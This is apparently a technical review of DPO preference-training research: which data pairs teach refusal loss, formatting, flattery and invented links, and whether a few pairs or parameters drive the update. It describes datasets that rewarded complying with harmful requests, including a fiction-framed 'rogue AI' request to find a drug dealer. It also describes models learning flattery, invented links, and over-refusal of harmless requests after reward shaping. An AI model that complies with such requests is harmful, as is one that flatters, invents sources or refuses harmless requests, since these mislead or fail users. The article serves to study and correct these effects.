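The extra term acts by changing pair weights. If $\lambda$ is 2 and the chosen response scores 1 higher for an unwanted concept, the pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, instead of 0.50. If the rejected response scores 1 higher, the pair starts at 0.88 and its weight stays above 0.50 until its margin reaches 2. A negative $\lambda$ has the opposite effect and strengthens the concept. The term can change the size of a pair's update but not reverse its direction, because the weight is always positive. So reward shaping can only work with pairs whose responses differ in the concept.

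The first test used traits that the researchers had planted in the training data. They added the trait to the chosen responses in about 5 per cent of the DPO pairs and rewrote about 5 per cent of the earlier fine-tuning responses to show it too. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in about half of its responses on a set of benchmark tasks. The interventions substantially reduced the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which isn't tied to particular words.

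The model learned a trait planted in the DPO pairs only if fine-tuning had already made that trait fairly likely, or if the researchers used a lower beta and a higher learning rate, which damaged other abilities. What a model learns from preference data therefore depends on what it was already likely to write.

### Refusals

The response-wide scores showed that Dolci contains groups of pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. According to Goodfire, these prompts often present the request as fiction. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and to find a dealer who can supply a particular substance. Bhalla and colleagues checked the effect on four models, of which three were trained on Dolci and one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, was trained on the similar Tulu 3 mixture.

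For the filtering runs, they scored each response along a direction associated with refusal and dropped the 5 per cent of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest relative to the chosen one. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful responses across several safety tests, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
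|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

DPO made all four models answer more harmful requests and more harmless ones, which suggests that it taught them to refuse less in general. The filtering runs are good evidence that the data caused this, because without the selected pairs, no model gave more harmful responses than it had before DPO. DPO had also raised average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks by 3 to 12 points, and filtering changed those gains by at most 1 point. A small share of the pairs thus caused the loss of safety, but this finding covers only one behaviour and does not show that a few pairs produced the whole update.

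In Dolci, the labels themselves favoured compliance. This differs from the cause in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the judge had ranked refusals higher but DPO still reduced them because the paired responses were similar.

Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. Goodfire calls the repaired training a Pareto improvement, meaning that nothing got worse, because both safety and benchmark performance improved. That description doesn't account for the refusals of harmless requests. For the two smaller models, the published figures are the best of several settings, so they may somewhat overstate how well the interventions work.

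Steering worked less well. To strengthen refusals, the researchers first steered against refusal while the model processed the chosen responses, so that it would have to learn refusal more strongly to compensate. This left 17.9 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses harmful, little better than plain DPO. It also made the refusal direction less effective for steering the model after training. Training may have bypassed the intervention rather than strengthening refusal as intended. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the preference against refusing, reduced harmful responses to 8.8 per cent. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement.

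Plain DPO, by contrast, made the models refuse less often, but the original refusal direction still controlled refusals much as before.

### Formatting and its spill-over

Formatting was among the most widespread features found using the scores, and DPO increased it. It is also convenient to test because a simple text search can count it. Bhalla and colleagues chose five attributes (bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables) and tried, one attribute at a time, to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning them.

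Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring pre-DPO rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. But almost every method also reduced attributes it did not target. For example, a linear probe trained to detect bold text seemed to respond to formatting in general, so filtering by its scores also removed tokens with other kinds of formatting.

Interventions based on a single SAE feature spilled over less, but they also reduced the targeted attribute less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE had split each attribute across several features, so acting on one left the others in place. The spill-over fits Ferrao and colleagues' finding that style features as a group are an easy way to satisfy preference data.

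### Narrow behaviours that survived the interventions

The prompt-specific scores led to four stranger behaviours. Some pairs rewarded long answers that explained which machine-learning dataset suited a research idea, and the trained model became better at naming a benchmark from its description. Others rewarded a vivid, crude genre of fan fiction, praise for people who asked physics questions, or web links in answers about sensitive topics.

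The table shows each behaviour on 100 test prompts, with the lowest result any intervention achieved. The physics test prompts contained nonsense equations, and a judge rated the praise in the answers from 1 to 7.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hidden benchmark (share of prompts) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Fan-fiction content (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
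| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise on physics questions (average rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

All four grew under DPO, as the scores had predicted. The interventions had much less effect than in the refusal experiments. To reduce the invented links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, nearly 4 per cent of the dataset. This undid only 15 per cent of the increase, though it was the only statistically significant result of the four. Reward shaping undid 44 per cent of the increase in physics praise. When they removed the whole cluster of fan-fiction prompts, the score rose slightly, from 3.87 to 3.91.

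These failures weaken the claim that the identified pairs caused the behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues argue that each behaviour combines concepts that other pairs also teach. For example, the rejected response in the fan-fiction pairs is a polite refusal, so any other pair that favours compliance over refusal could have the same effect. They also found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, so DPO may only have amplified what the model had already learned from them. Similarly, a general push towards longer and more authoritative answers could increase the number of links even if no pairs contained any.

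An intervention can also fail when the data contains too few relevant pairs. Bhalla and colleagues found few pairs in Dolci, outside those about physics, that clearly rewarded flattery. The model already scored high on a broad set of flattery tests before DPO, and training changed its score only slightly. Stronger reward shaping returned the score to about its level before DPO but no lower, and very strong shaping reduced accuracy. This would be expected if reward shaping can only reweight pairs whose responses differ in the targeted concept.

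Where pairs did differ, the researchers could steer the outcome. They made a model steadily more playful by shaping the reward across the whole dataset, but average accuracy fell by 0.3 points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. They then rewarded a poetic style only in the roughly 6,400 pairs with creative writing, 2.4 per cent of the data. The model's stories and poems changed markedly and scored higher on a creative-writing benchmark, while its other answers stayed nearly the same. Preference data can therefore teach a style that appears only in one context.

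### Which features human labels reward

For the data to make a feature recur in the trained model, the paired responses must usually differ in that feature and the labels must favour one side of the difference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the first measurable preferences and the second expressed preferences, and study both in seven feedback datasets.

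They used SAEs differently from Bhalla and colleagues. They used a separate model to compute a text embedding for each response, a vector that summarises its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model described each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when the two responses are equally long.

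The way the responses were written determined what the labels could measure, because a judge can't express a preference about environmental values if both responses in every pair treat the subject alike. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content.

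Some preferences, including those for direct answers and structured formatting, appeared in most datasets, but others reversed between datasets. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Jokes and informal language helped on Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix such datasets, which may give the model contradictory signals.

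Preference labels can also depend on a feature for reasons that should not generalise. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

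These features give some support to the idea that preferences are concentrated in a few concepts. Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well different models predicted the labels. The SAE features reached 0.67 on average and an explicit reward model reached 0.77. On average over the datasets, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and larger SAEs added little.

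However, this concentration is in the labels. The study did not measure how DPO training changes a model, and a model could learn some of these features much more strongly than others. The researchers also fixed the number of active features in advance and excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Correctness would probably matter more on those questions, and text embeddings do not capture it well.

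They did show that a small change in the labels can alter what a model learns. On LMArena data, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs in which users had voted against a refusal. An explicit reward model trained on the original labels ranked only 8.9 per cent of safety questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With 1,000 pairs swapped, it ranked 46.2 per cent correctly, with no clear loss elsewhere. So labels that favour compliance affect an explicit reward model as well as the DPO-trained models in the Dolci experiments.

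### Habits of the models that wrote the responses

Some preference datasets are built without judging individual responses. Under the delta learning hypothesis, a developer can take two models from the same family and always label the larger one's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that any consistent difference between the two models' responses then predicts the label, whether or not it makes a response better.

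Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the larger and smaller model's responses that have some feature, such as bold text. If the two models write independently, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 40 per cent, a rule that picks the response with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, picks the larger model's response 75 per cent of the time. More data does not reduce this bias, because every new pair comes from the same two models.

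An average over the dataset can also hide a bias. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80 per cent of its mathematics answers and 20 per cent of its chat answers, and the smaller one does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model uses bold half the time and the overall accuracy is 50 per cent. The accuracy within each kind of prompt is 80 per cent, and a language model can easily distinguish mathematics from chat. Such a feature would show up only if the analysis separated the prompts, as the prompt-specific scores do.

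To test the effect, Curci and colleagues took a dataset of response pairs that came from many models and were labelled by a language-model judge. They kept the prompts but had pairs of models write new responses, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Models trained on these pairs ranked them correctly more often than models trained on the original data ranked theirs, with a difference in accuracy of about 27 per cent. They also reached larger margins, but their benchmark results improved less. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

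| Trained model | Many generators and a judge | Two generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Curci and colleagues conclude that DPO exploited patterns in how the generators wrote. Length was one possible pattern, since the larger model wrote the longer answer in more than 80 per cent of cases for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs showed no such tendency and still gave poor results. The OLMo models did differ in formatting. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only 11 features, such as bold text and answer markers, separated one OLMo 2 pair's responses with an AUC of 0.83. For a second pair, which the researchers picked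 as an extreme case, the AUC was 1.00.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset. A larger gap in quality between the two generators would also make the pairs easier to rank. The original data has more generators than the two-generator data, but it also has a judge.

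The runs with nine generators and no judge help to separate these factors. They improved on the two-generator average for three of the four models, but closed at most two fifths of the gap to the original data. Part of that improvement may come from how the generators were chosen rather than from their diversity. Curci and colleagues ranked the nine generators by their scores on three of the seven test benchmarks, including the instruction-following test on which the gains were largest. No test questions leaked into the training data, but the ranking favoured generators that followed instructions well.

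Dolci's developers built part of the dataset with the same size-based heuristic, which affects how to interpret the findings about it. In the physics examples that Bhalla and colleagues print, the chosen answers open by praising the question or sympathising with the asker, while the rejected answers go straight to the explanation. A larger generator that tends to praise such questions could produce this pattern even if no judge preferred flattery. Bhalla and colleagues do not separate the Dolci pairs by how the developers made them, so they cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the generator or from a judge's preference.

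## Do a few pairs and a few parameters carry the update?

DPO can leave most of a model's parameters almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared two released DPO models with their starting points and found that fewer than a fifth of the parameters had changed noticeably. Sasaki and Sato propose that this happens because a few preference pairs determine the direction of the update, and each of those pairs affects only a few parameters. They call this dual sparsity.

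The claims that a few pairs and a few parameters account for most of the update are both doubtful for a typical DPO run. The pairs have nearly equal weight after one pass through the data, and the number of parameters that change depends heavily on the learning rate and on how the training software rounds numbers.

### Why hard pairs come to dominate

Sasaki and Sato treat the model as linear near its starting point. Let $\Phi_i$ be the gradient feature vector of pair $i$ and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the parameters since training began. All margins start at zero, so for small changes

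$$m_i \approx \langle \Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

DPO then becomes ordinary logistic regression, with the vectors $\Phi_i$ as data and $\Delta\theta$ as the coefficients. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the total change after training time $T$ is

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

where $A_i$ is the accumulated weight of pair $i$.

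The argument also assumes that the data is separable, meaning that some change in the parameters would give every pair a positive margin. This assumption fails if two annotators rank the same pair in opposite ways, because the two judgments then have gradient feature vectors $\Phi$ and $-\Phi$. When the data is separable, making $\Delta\theta$ longer in a direction that ranks every pair correctly always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a minimum. The direction of $\Delta\theta$ instead approaches the maximum-margin direction, as in Razin and colleagues' theorem on unseen tokens. Here, that direction is the unit vector $u^*$ that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The vector $u^*$ is a weighted sum of the gradient feature vectors of the support pairs, which all have that smallest margin.

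Suppose two pairs have vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1). They start with equal weights, so the first step is along (3, 1). When the first pair's margin reaches 3, its weight is 0.047, while the second pair's margin is at least 6 and its weight at most 0.0025. Nearly all further movement therefore comes from the first pair. The update's direction slowly turns towards (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction, for which the first pair is the only support pair.

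The turn is slow because the weights that drive it keep shrinking. A single pair with a vector of length 1 takes 22 units of training time to reach a margin of 3 and 408 units to reach 6. The theorem therefore describes what happens after very long training.

### The bound on support pairs

Sasaki and Sato bound the number of support pairs, $s$, by

$$s \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\gamma_*^2}$$

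Here $K$ is the matrix of inner products between all the pairs' vectors, $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is its largest eigenvalue, and $\gamma_*$ is the smallest margin along $u^*$. The proof uses the fact that every support pair's vector has an inner product of exactly $\gamma_*$ with $u^*$. These inner products add up to $s\gamma_*$. Since $u^*$ has length 1, this total cannot exceed the length of the sum of the support pairs' vectors, which is at most $\sqrt{s\,\lambda_{\max}(K)}$. Squaring $s\gamma_* \le \sqrt{s\,\lambda_{\max}(K)}$ and rearranging gives the bound.

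The same argument applies to the whole dataset, because every other pair has an inner product of at least $\gamma_*$ with $u^*$. For $n$ pairs, it gives $n \le \lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma_*^2$. The bound is therefore at least the number of pairs in the dataset, so it cannot show that only a few of them are support pairs.

If 100 vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, $\gamma_*$ is 0.1 and the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the bound is 100, and every pair is a support pair. If the 100 vectors are identical, $\gamma_*$ is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 100. The bound is again 100, although a single pair is enough to determine the direction.

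Sasaki and Sato report values of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 of the pairs, respectively, are support pairs. Under their definitions, both values should be at least 100. They replace $\gamma_*$ with the smallest margin along the direction reached by the end of training, but this can only increase the ratio, so their calculation must depart from the stated formula.

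A maximum-margin tendency is compatible with many support pairs. A language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, so the pairs' vectors could be nearly at right angles, and the maximum-margin direction could then depend on almost all of them. Whether a few pairs dominate has to be measured.

### Accumulated weights and the number of passes

Sasaki and Sato trained four models with DPO on 1,000 pairs each, using HH-RLHF for the GPT-2 models and UltraFeedback for the larger ones. The table shows the percentage of the total accumulated weight held by the top tenth of pairs, with the number of passes in brackets.

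| Model | First measurement | Second measurement | Third measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9 (1) | 28.8 (100) | 39.6 (1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0 (1) | 32.3 (100) | 43.7 (1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8 (1) | 41.8 (2) | 52.5 (3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2 (1) | 39.9 (2) | 43.8 (3) |

The weights were nearly even after one pass in every model, and one pass is a common choice. Mukherjee and colleagues made one pass when they ran DPO on the preference data for Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) also uses one. Ren and Sutherland trained for longer, with eight passes. These examples do not establish what most developers do, but they show that the heavily concentrated weights come from longer training than many DPO runs use.

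A single pass over a large dataset involves many more updates than one over 1,000 pairs, so the model may already rank later pairs correctly by the time it trains on them. Those pairs would receive small weights, and the weights would then depend on the order of the data as well as on which pairs are hard.

The sharp rise in the top tenth's share between the first and second passes of the larger models is also hard to explain. Suppose Llama's first pass added 100 units of weight, of which the pairs that later made up the top tenth received at most 11.75. They would have needed at least 52 more units to hold 41.8 per cent of the total after the second pass, even if no other pair received any. If both passes had equally many steps, these pairs' average weight must have more than quadrupled, whereas a pair's weight normally falls as training fits it. The figures would make more sense if each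 described a single pass, but Sasaki and Sato define them as running totals.

Pairs with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because some have longer gradient feature vectors than others. If a tenth of the pairs had vectors five times as long as the rest, they would account for 36 per cent of the summed lengths. Sasaki and Sato do not report these lengths, so a few pairs could still dominate a one-pass run for a reason unrelated to the maximum margin.

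The linear approximation also becomes less reliable as training continues. In the GPT-2 Medium run with 100 pairs, the average log-probability of the rejected responses fell from −259 after the first pass to −437 after the thousandth, while that of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308. The theorem predicts that a few pairs will dominate only after long training, when the model may have changed too much for the gradients from the start of training to describe it.

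### Gradients with mostly small entries

For the parameters, Sasaki and Sato examined a representative gradient feature vector from each of five models, using 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Under DPO, between 91 and 95 per cent of each vector's entries were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent under supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. They attribute the difference to cancellation between the gradients of tokens the two responses share.

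This explanation applies only when the two responses overlap. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the effect may weaken or vanish when the responses have different topics or formats, and their theorem assumes sparse gradients rather than deriving them from DPO. In UltraFeedback, the responses come from different models and often diverge early, so the high share of near-zero entries there may also have another cause.

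One possible reason the DPO vector has more near-zero entries is that it includes a factor of beta, which the supervised vector lacks. At a beta of 0.1, every DPO entry is a tenth of its unscaled size, so more entries fall below any fixed threshold. Sasaki and Sato give neither the beta they used nor the threshold for counting an entry as near zero. Rescaling both vectors to the same length before counting would remove the difference in scale.

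The theorem then combines the two kinds of sparsity. If each support pair's vector has at most $k$ non-zero entries, their weighted sum has at most $s \times k$. Even if we accept the reported limits on support pairs, this does not guarantee a sparse update:

| Model | Reported limit on support pairs | Entries not near zero | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 14 | 8.7% | 122% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11 | 5.2% | 57% |

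The product for GPT-2 Small allows more parameters to change than the model has, and the product for GPT-2 Medium allows more than half to change. These products are rough because the limits come from 100 HH-RLHF pairs, while the shares of entries come from UltraFeedback. The actual update could be sparser if the pairs affect the same parameters. But the theorem counts entries that are exactly zero, and many near-zero entries could add up to a visible change.

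### Which parameters change

Mukherjee and colleagues avoided these difficulties by comparing each model's stored parameters before and after training. They counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model unchanged and 95.2 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of parameters unchanged in the models they examined.

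These figures depend on the tolerance. Both models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.001, the gap is about 0.0000076, so a parameter of that size can move to the next value without counting as changed. At the strictest tolerance tested, the unchanged shares fell to 76.0 and 87.6 per cent.

The changed parameters were spread across the layers, and almost every weight matrix had a similar share of changes, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes were also close to full rank, meaning that they spanned nearly as many independent directions as each matrix allows. In the smaller DPO model, their rank averaged 99.8 per cent of the maximum. A sparse change can have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1 per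 cent of its entries but can affect all 1,000 directions. A full-rank change can still be much larger in one direction than in the rest, so this result does not settle whether DPO shifts activations mainly along one direction.

To test whether the changed parameters were sufficient, Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run from the same starting point, but updated only the parameters that had changed in the first run. The restricted model averaged 41.9 per cent on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 per cent for full training, so updating those parameters was enough to do at least as well on these tests. But the researchers could identify them only after completing the full run.

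They also report that 94.0 per cent of the two models' parameters matched, and that all of them matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. Much of this agreement could arise because training changes most parameters very little. If the full run resembled the released Tulu model, about 81 per cent of its parameters would match the model it started from at the original tolerance. At the run's peak learning rate of 0.0000005, a parameter would need about 200 typical steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

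Other results indicate that the DPO loss does not cause sparse updates. DPO left only 7.7 per cent of parameters unchanged in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, without preference pairs, left 91.2 per cent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the main cause of sparsity is training on text the model was already likely to produce. However, they relied partly on public models whose training differed in several ways, and did not vary the learning rate or number format in these comparisons.

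### Rounding, learning rates and optimisers

Later work focuses on those two settings. BF16 keeps so few digits that a parameter must typically change by about 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a parameter of 0.01, that is 0.000039. Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so each step is usually about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. At the learning rate of Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO run, a parameter of 0.01 would need about 78 steps in the same direction to reach a new BF16 value.

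Whether those steps accumulate depends on the training software. Many systems keep a master copy of the parameters in 32-bit format (FP32) and round it to BF16 only for computation, so small steps add up in the master copy. If the software stores only BF16 values, it can round away every step, leaving the parameter unchanged.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that during GRPO training on mathematics, about 99 per cent of gradient entries were non-zero at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the stored BF16 parameters did not change from one step to the next. Fewer parameters stayed unchanged when the learning rate was higher. Dense gradients can therefore produce sparse updates, but these figures describe single steps and are not comparable with the totals for a complete DPO run.

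Using Adam weakens the link that Sasaki and Sato draw between sparse gradients and sparse updates. Their theory assumes plain gradient descent, where a parameter with a gradient a thousandth the size of another's moves a thousandth as far. With steady gradients, Adam moves both parameters by nearly the same amount, unless the smaller gradient is negligible. A near-zero entry in the gradient feature vector can therefore lead to an ordinary-sized change. Adam also alters the path of training, so the direction of the update need not approach the maximum-margin vector in their theorem.

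Two other studies changed the precision or learning rate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated reinforcement-learning runs in FP32 and found that performance was the same but the updates were not sparse. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which studies rounding in models that control robots, points out that *RL's Razor* gives no numbers for this comparison. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, increased the learning rate in reinforcement learning and found that the sparsity largely disappeared.

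*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence on DPO. It measured how much of the update survives during DPO training of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when parameters are stored directly in BF16. The surviving share grows with the learning rate, whereas updates to an FP32 master copy can change every parameter. This does not establish how much of the sparsity in the Tulu models came from rounding, but DPO needs very low learning rates, and rounding hides the most changes at low rates. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates, so its denser updates may reflect the learning rate as much as the loss.

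Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models that other researchers had trained from the same starting point, using different data and reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one layer, the Jaccard overlap between two models' sets of changed parameters (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. They conclude that the starting model steers training towards particular parameters, and that BF16 makes this preference look like sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly found that, with DPO, about 60 per cent of the parameters changed under one random seed also changed under another, compared with 37 per cent by chance.

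Some of this overlap could come from rounding, because small parameters need smaller steps to reach a new BF16 value, and every run from the same model starts with the same small parameters. The FP32 result shows that training does not have to be sparse, but if performance stayed the same, the small changes that BF16 had removed were not needed for it.

The share of parameters that change also depends on the optimiser. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute sparsity to rounding, which removes very small updates, and suggest that Adam enlarges updates that would otherwise be lost. In their reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, a version of Adam changed about 9 per cent of parameters and plain gradient descent about 0.01 per cent. Test results were similar, so the number of parameters that change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

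### What sparse updates mean for merging

Developers sometimes train separate models for different aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then combine them by adding both updates to the original parameters. Sasaki and Sato argue that sparse updates make this easier. In the linear approximation, adding one task's update changes the margin of a pair from the other task by the inner product of that update with the pair's vector. If the update and the vector have few active parameters in common, this interference should be small.

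In GPT-2, interference between two tasks was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Interference here is the inner product between the update direction for one task and the average gradient feature vector for the other. However, the DPO vectors again include beta, and the inner products are not adjusted for the vectors' lengths. If beta was 0.1, this would account for a factor of 10, leaving an advantage of 1.1 to 3.5 times.

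Their other measure, which is unaffected by scale, is the Jaccard overlap between the 1 per cent of entries with the largest values in each of two tasks' average vectors. It ranged from 11 to 25 per cent with DPO and from 49 to 68 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.5 per cent, so the DPO tasks still shared many of their most active parameters.

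Sasaki and Sato ran a more practical test by merging helpfulness and harmlessness training in GPT-2 Medium. The DPO scores fell by 0.027 (from 0.668) and 0.026 (from 0.645), while the supervised fine-tuning scores fell by 0.110 (from 0.631) and 0.102 (from 0.625). With UltraFeedback as the second task, the drops were 0.036 and 0.014 for DPO and 0.096 and 0.030 for supervised fine-tuning. Merging lowered the supervised scores about two to four times as much as the DPO scores. The experiment did not vary sparsity separately from the training method, so it cannot show that sparsity caused the smaller drops.

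Sparse updates can also merge badly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, merged 7-billion-parameter models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. With every standard merging method they tried, the merged model did worse on GSM8K, a mathematics test, than the two original models did on average. This happened even though the models' updates were sparse and nearly at right angles to each other, which should keep interference low. When the same methods merged models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the results were better than the originals' average.

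Wu and colleagues suggest that separate reinforcement-learning runs find different and fragile solutions to the same task. Simple averaging also weakens unrelated updates. It preserves two identical updates in full but keeps only half of each when they are at right angles. Sasaki and Sato merged models with different aims and tuned the strength of the combined update, so their result may not conflict with that of Wu and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that low overlap helps keep different skills separate but doesn't ensure that a merged model works well.

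### The same tendency in explicit reward models

The argument about hard pairs also applies to an explicit reward model, which uses the same logistic loss, if $\Phi_i$ is defined as the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers the simplest case, a frozen network with a linear output layer. Any resulting concentration on a few pairs is therefore not specific to DPO.

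In that simplest case, if each hidden representation contains 4,096 numbers, a combination of at most 4,096 pairs can express the maximum-margin direction, however many pairs the dataset contains. That is under 7 per cent of a dataset of 60,000 pairs. DPO has no comparable guarantee when it trains billions of parameters. Even in the simplest case, a linear layer with 4,096 inputs may not be able to separate 60,000 imperfectly labelled pairs, and the maximum-margin result would then not apply.

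The two methods may also concentrate on hard pairs at different speeds. In the linear approximation with plain gradient descent, DPO's margins initially grow in proportion to beta squared, so the pair weights stay nearly equal for longer when beta is small. An explicit reward model has no beta. Testing whether this matters would require tracking the accumulated weights of both methods on the same pairs, but Sasaki and Sato report these weights only for DPO.

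No published study appears to have measured how many parameters change when developers train an explicit reward model on preference pairs. The closest figure is for the critic in PPO, a network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. In 2026 experiments with Qwen3-8B, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training with Adam changed about 61 per cent of the critic's parameters but only 12 per cent of the policy's. Plain gradient descent changed only 8 per cent of the critic's parameters. The critic learns from the policy's own responses rather than from preference pairs, so these results do not show how a reward model would compare with DPO. A fair comparison would use the same starting model, pairs, optimiser and number format, and report results over a range of learning rates.

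## Do explicit reward models pick up the same features?

When DPO and a reward model use the same fixed features and train on the same preference pairs, they learn the same weights, including any weight on length or flattery. This may not hold for real networks, which learn their own features during training. Researchers have measured biases towards length, formatting and agreement with the user in explicit reward models, and growing answer length in DPO-trained policies, but mostly in separate studies with different data.

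### The case where both learn the same weights

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe each response by a fixed vector of features $\phi(x,y)$. Core features, such as correctness, determine which response people prefer. Spurious features, such as length, may correlate with the preference in the training data, but that correlation can vanish or reverse once the model is in use. The policy is log-linear, which means that its probabilities depend on a weighted sum of the features:

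$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

The reference model has the same form, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The normalising terms cancel within a pair, so DPO's margin is

$$m = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot\Delta\phi, \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$$

and DPO becomes logistic regression on the feature differences. So does training a linear reward model $r = w\cdot\phi$, whose margin is $w\cdot\Delta\phi$. If the pairs determine a single best $w$, DPO's solution satisfies $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) = w$. Reinforcement learning against that reward model, with the same beta and run to its optimum, then gives the same policy as DPO.

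This example uses two features, correctness and length. In every pair, one response is correct and the other wrong, and one is long and the other short, so each feature difference is +1 or −1. The table gives the best weights $w$ for four versions of the data.

| Training data | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the correct response 80% of the time, whatever its length | 1.39 | 0 |
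| Judge picks it 90% of the time if it is the longer one and 60% if it is the shorter | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| As in the first row, but the features omit correctness, and the correct response is longer in 90% of pairs | – | 1.05 |
| As in the second row, with both kinds of pair equally common and an equal number of ties added | 1.13 | 0.35 |

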